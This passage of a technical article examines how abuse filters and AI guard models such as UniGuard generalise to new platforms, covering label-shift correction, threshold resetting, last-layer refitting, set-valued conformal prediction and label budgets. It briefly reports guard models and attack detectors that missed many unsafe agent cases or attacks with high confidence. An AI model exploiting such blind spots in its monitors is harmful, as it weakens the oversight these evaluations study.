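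How the versions are tied together doesn't seem to matter much. Requiring similar predictions for versions of the same case, or comparing examples in threes, gave average F1 scores within half a point of the full method's. A loss that pulled all unsafe cases towards a single average did far worse, scoring 49.6. Larger models helped little, with an 8-billion-parameter model scoring 69.2.

These F1 scores are still modest. UniGuard scored 66.4 on ATBench and 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, while a filter that flags everything would score 66.7 on a test where half of the cases are unsafe. The original model scored 9.8 and 4.3, which means it missed nearly all the unsafe cases, so part of the gain could come from flagging more. PolicyGuard, a larger model built for policy violations, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but 7.1 on ATBench, so UniGuard's advantage is that it performs similarly on both.

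The new interfaces are also less new than they may sound, because Pham and colleagues had trained UniGuard on thousands of agent records before testing it on ATBench. When they removed the single-agent records from training but kept the multi-agent ones, its ATBench score fell from 66.4 to 62.4. They didn't publish a test with both kinds removed.

One language model wrote all the conversations and agent records, with instructions to keep each case's label. The model may simplify how real agents behave, or change a case enough to make the label wrong. None of the tests involve a new population of users. Pham and colleagues say they studied generalisation across interfaces, not to new kinds of content or harm. A company could use the same method to rewrite a newspaper comment as a gaming message, but any information the message added about gamers would come from what the language model had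 already learned. If the two sites have different rules, the rewritten comment may also need a different label.

### Using a little data from the new platform

Comments from the parents' forum are the most direct evidence of how parents write. Training on them is no longer strict domain generalisation, because the forum becomes one of the training environments. The classifier can't be used there until some comments have been collected, and doing well on the forum isn't evidence that it will do well on a fifth website.

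In an experiment with UniGuard, Pham and colleagues added training data based on PolicyGuardBench's own policies. F1 rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on that benchmark, but by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks.

Unlabelled comments are enough to correct for label shift. Suppose a filter catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, as in the earlier example. If it flags a share $s$ of the comments on the new forum, the share that is abusive is

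$$\frac{s-0.05}{0.90-0.05}.$$

A flag rate of 6.7% therefore means 2% of the comments are abusive. The engineers can then adjust the filter's probabilities. A comment that would have a 60% chance of being abusive on a site where 20% of comments are abusive has an 11% chance on this forum.

This correction assumes that the comments within each class haven't changed. If parents' harmless uses of "trash" raise the false alarm rate to 10%, the filter flags 11.6% of comments, and the formula estimates that 7.8% are abusive when the true figure is 2%. The engineers couldn't tell from the higher flag rate whether abuse or false alarms had increased. Tsibulsky and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Guan and Tibshirani that uses unlabelled data from the new environment to guarantee how often a prediction includes the true label, but it also requires assumptions about what stays the same.

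A few labels can resolve the ambiguity, and the simplest way to use them is to reset the threshold. With 1,000 acceptable comments from the forum, engineers can choose a threshold that flags ten of them, and the true false alarm rate will then probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. This would fix the kind of failure Biswas found, where a detector set to flag 1% of benign documents flagged 40% on another dataset. Resetting the threshold doesn't change how the filter ranks comments, so it can't help if harmless comments score higher than abusive ones.

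One can also use labels to refit the network's last layer while keeping its representation. The example with scores for threats, "trash" and "sheep" shows how much this can help on the parents' forum, where the environmental mean is $(-2,0)$. The table covers the case where there are enough labels to find the best weights.

| Scores kept by the representation | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
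|---|---|---|
| Threats, "trash" and "sheep" | 28.2% | 98.7% |
| Threats and the sum of the other two | 28.2% | 95.8% |
| Threats only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The refitted classifier learns that "trash" now indicates an acceptable comment. The invariant representation performs best without any labels from the forum but worst with them, because it has discarded information that is useful there. A company that expects to collect labels from each new customer may therefore prefer a representation that keeps all the information. This fits the results in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, where changing only the final classifier gave significant improvements.

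The number of labels needed depends on the size of the last layer. Suppose the representation has 768 features, of which only the three scores are informative, and engineers weight each feature by the difference between its averages in the two classes. With 20 labels divided equally between the classes, the classifier is right about 78% of the time, which is worse than using threats alone without any labels. With 100 labels it is right about 92% of the time. But if one comment in fifty is abusive, moderators would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen comments to find the 50 abusive ones needed.

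### Returning a set of labels

A company with no data from the new platform can also let its classifier return both labels, "abusive" and "acceptable", when it is uncertain, and have a moderator decide. This may prevent some confident mistakes, though it adds no information about the new platform.

Tsibulsky and colleagues aim for the smallest sets that include the true label often enough. If $h(x)$ is the set that the classifier returns, they solve

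$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h(x_i)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\left[y\notin h(X)\mid Y=y\right]\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}\text{ and every label } y.$$

With $\gamma=10\%$, the sets must include the correct label for at least 90% of the abusive comments and at least 90% of the acceptable comments on each training site. SET-COVER trains a network with a separate penalty weight for each site and label. Each weight rises while the sets miss the 90% target for that site and label, and falls once they meet it.

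A simpler method, robust conformal prediction, starts with an ordinarily trained classifier. For each label, it calculates the threshold needed to reach the target on each site, then uses the lowest of these thresholds everywhere. If 90% of abusive comments score above 0.7 on the newspaper's site, above 0.55 on the gaming forum and above 0.4 on the video site, the method includes "abusive" whenever the score exceeds 0.4.

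The published guarantee is that a linear classifier that meets the target in every training environment probably also meets it in nearly all new ones, provided that the inputs within each class are Gaussian with covariance matrices that differ only in scale. As calculated earlier, allowing failure in 10% of environments takes about 5,500 training environments for ten features. Standard learning theory for classifiers with no training failures suggests a number nearer 700. Both are far more than three websites. Each environment also needs about 2,300 examples of each label if recall may fall 10 points below the target. Each of these three figures must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

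Far fewer environments are enough if engineers fit only the thresholds. Suppose the classifier was trained on other data, the $n$ sites used for the thresholds are random draws, and each supplies plenty of comments. For a given label, the next site's threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ thresholds, so it is the lowest with probability $1/(n+1)$. With two labels, the chance of missing the target on the new site is at most $2/(n+1)$. This bound is 50% for three sites, 18% for ten and 10% for 19. The argument needs no assumption about how sites differ, but it doesn't limit the size of the sets. It also doesn't cover the published version of the robust method, which uses the same environments to train the classifier and set the thresholds.

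Tsibulsky and colleagues tested both methods on data from WILDS, with 20 to 500 training environments. The table shows how many new environments met the 90% target for every label, with the median of the average set size in brackets.

| Task | Training environments | Ordinary training | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 20 patients | 63% (1.0) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
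| Land use, three types | 20 combinations of area and year | 8% (1.0) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Animals, three species | 80 camera traps | 71% (1.0) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

On land use, SET-COVER's sets averaged only slightly more than one label, and it met the target in nine times as many environments as ordinary training did. The robust method's 93% on tissue slides is less useful because its sets averaged 1.79 labels, so it returned both possible labels for about four patches in five. On product reviews, SET-COVER had 500 training environments and met a target of 80% recall for 98% of new reviewers, but its sets contained an average of 2.7 of the five possible star ratings.

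IRM did poorly in the same setting. In a separate comparison, it met the 90% target for 13% of new patients, 3% of new areas and years, and 50% of new camera traps, while ordinary training met it for 61%, 9% and 71%. SET-COVER had an advantage over both because it could return more than one label.

Tsibulsky and colleagues also tried artificial data that violated the guarantee's condition on covariance, and performance remained stable. With 25 training environments, SET-COVER met the target in 92% of new environments when the data had ten features and in 68% when it had 50.

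A guard model can similarly abstain on every case where its confidence is below a threshold. Pham and colleagues chose UniGuard's threshold on their own synthetic data so that the model would classify at least 80% of cases. On the three new benchmarks it classified 73% to 78%, while a version without the calibration loss classified only 34% to 42%, so the threshold transferred much better with that loss. But the version without it had a higher F1 on the cases it classified, as one would expect if those were only the easiest. Comparing the two versions at the same share of classified cases would show which has the more informative confidence scores.

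On PolicyGuardBench, abstaining on 22% of cases raised UniGuard's F1 by only 2.4 points, so UniGuard must have made many of its errors with high confidence. Abstaining can't correct such errors. The detectors that Biswas tested scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe, and would have abstained on very few of them. Abstaining also can't help when the rules differ between environments. A filter trained on sites that allow sarcasm may label a sarcastic comment acceptable with high confidence, which is correct for those sites, and return only that label on a forum that forbids sarcasm.

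### Spending 10,000 labels

Suppose the company can pay for 10,000 labels. It could label 3,333 comments from each of three platforms or 1,000 from each of ten. If 2% of comments are abusive, it would get about 67 abusive comments per platform in the first case and 20 in the second.

In Li and colleagues' upper bound on error, at 90% confidence, the term for the number of environments falls from 2.35 with three platforms to 1.29 with ten. The term for the total number of examples is 0.04 in both cases. Since error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound guarantees nothing with either three or ten platforms.

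Zheng's formula instead implies that it would be best to put all 10,000 labels into a single platform. For a fixed total number of labels, one of its terms stays the same and another grows as the number of examples per platform falls. The remaining term measures the average distance between the training platforms and the new ones, which on average doesn't depend on how many platforms the company samples. This is another reason not to use the formula for this decision, besides the error in its proof.

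A standard calculation from survey sampling is more useful. Suppose the company wants to know how often comments containing "trash" are abusive on a typical platform. Let this share vary between platforms with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $E$ platforms and $M$ labelled comments containing the word in total, the standard error of the estimated average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{E}+\frac{p(1-p)}{M}},$$

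where $p$ is the average share. The table uses $p=75\%$ and assumes that one comment in twenty contains the word. In the lower two rows, adding a platform costs as much as 800 labels, because the company has to arrange access and teach moderators the rules.

| Assumptions | Standard error, three platforms | Standard error, ten platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms differ by 20 points, no set-up cost | 11.7 points | 6.6 points |
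| Platforms differ by 5 points, no set-up cost | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Platforms differ by 20 points, set-up cost | 11.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Platforms differ by 5 points, set-up cost | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |

Ten platforms are better unless they are similar to one another and expensive to add. The company won't know $\tau$ in advance, and three platforms would give it only a rough estimate. If the shares follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to about six times the one observed on three platforms. With ten, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

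Ten platforms also help more than three with unreliable features. They can reveal up to nine independent directions of variation, compared with two, and far fewer worthless features would correlate with abuse in the same direction on all ten by chance. Both advantages depend on accurate averages from each platform. With 1,000 labels per platform, about 50 comments on each contain "trash", which is enough to tell whether 90% or 60% of such comments are abusive. A word that appears in one comment in 200 would occur only about five times per platform, too few to show how it relates to abuse. Even 17 occurrences on each of three platforms would leave this uncertain.

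Testing is another reason to choose ten platforms. The company could train the classifier on five and test it on the other five. If the platforms were drawn at random and the classifier passed all five tests, the company could be 95% confident that the classifier would fail on no more than 45% of platforms. With three platforms, the company could train on two and test on one, and a pass would show, at the same confidence level, only that the classifier would fail on no more than 95% of platforms.

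Concentrating the labels on fewer platforms makes more sense for methods that need precise estimates from each one. An estimated recall of 90% has a standard error of about 7 points with 20 abusive comments and 4 points with 67. Thresholds for set-valued prediction would therefore be unreliable on each of the ten platforms unless the company looked for more abusive comments. ISR-Cov could in theory work with two platforms, but only if the variance of every environmental feature changes between them.

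The calculations don't show which platforms to choose. Ten gaming forums with the same owner could be less informative than a newspaper, a gaming forum and a parents' forum. The calculations also don't show how much a better estimate for one word improves a whole classifier. Wang, Bai and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment with one to six image sources, but they may not have kept the total number of images fixed. A company could test it on an existing collection by training one filter on 3,333 comments from each of three platforms and another on 1,000 from each of ten, then comparing them on platforms not used to train either. Repeating this with different training platforms would show how much the result depends on the choice of platforms.
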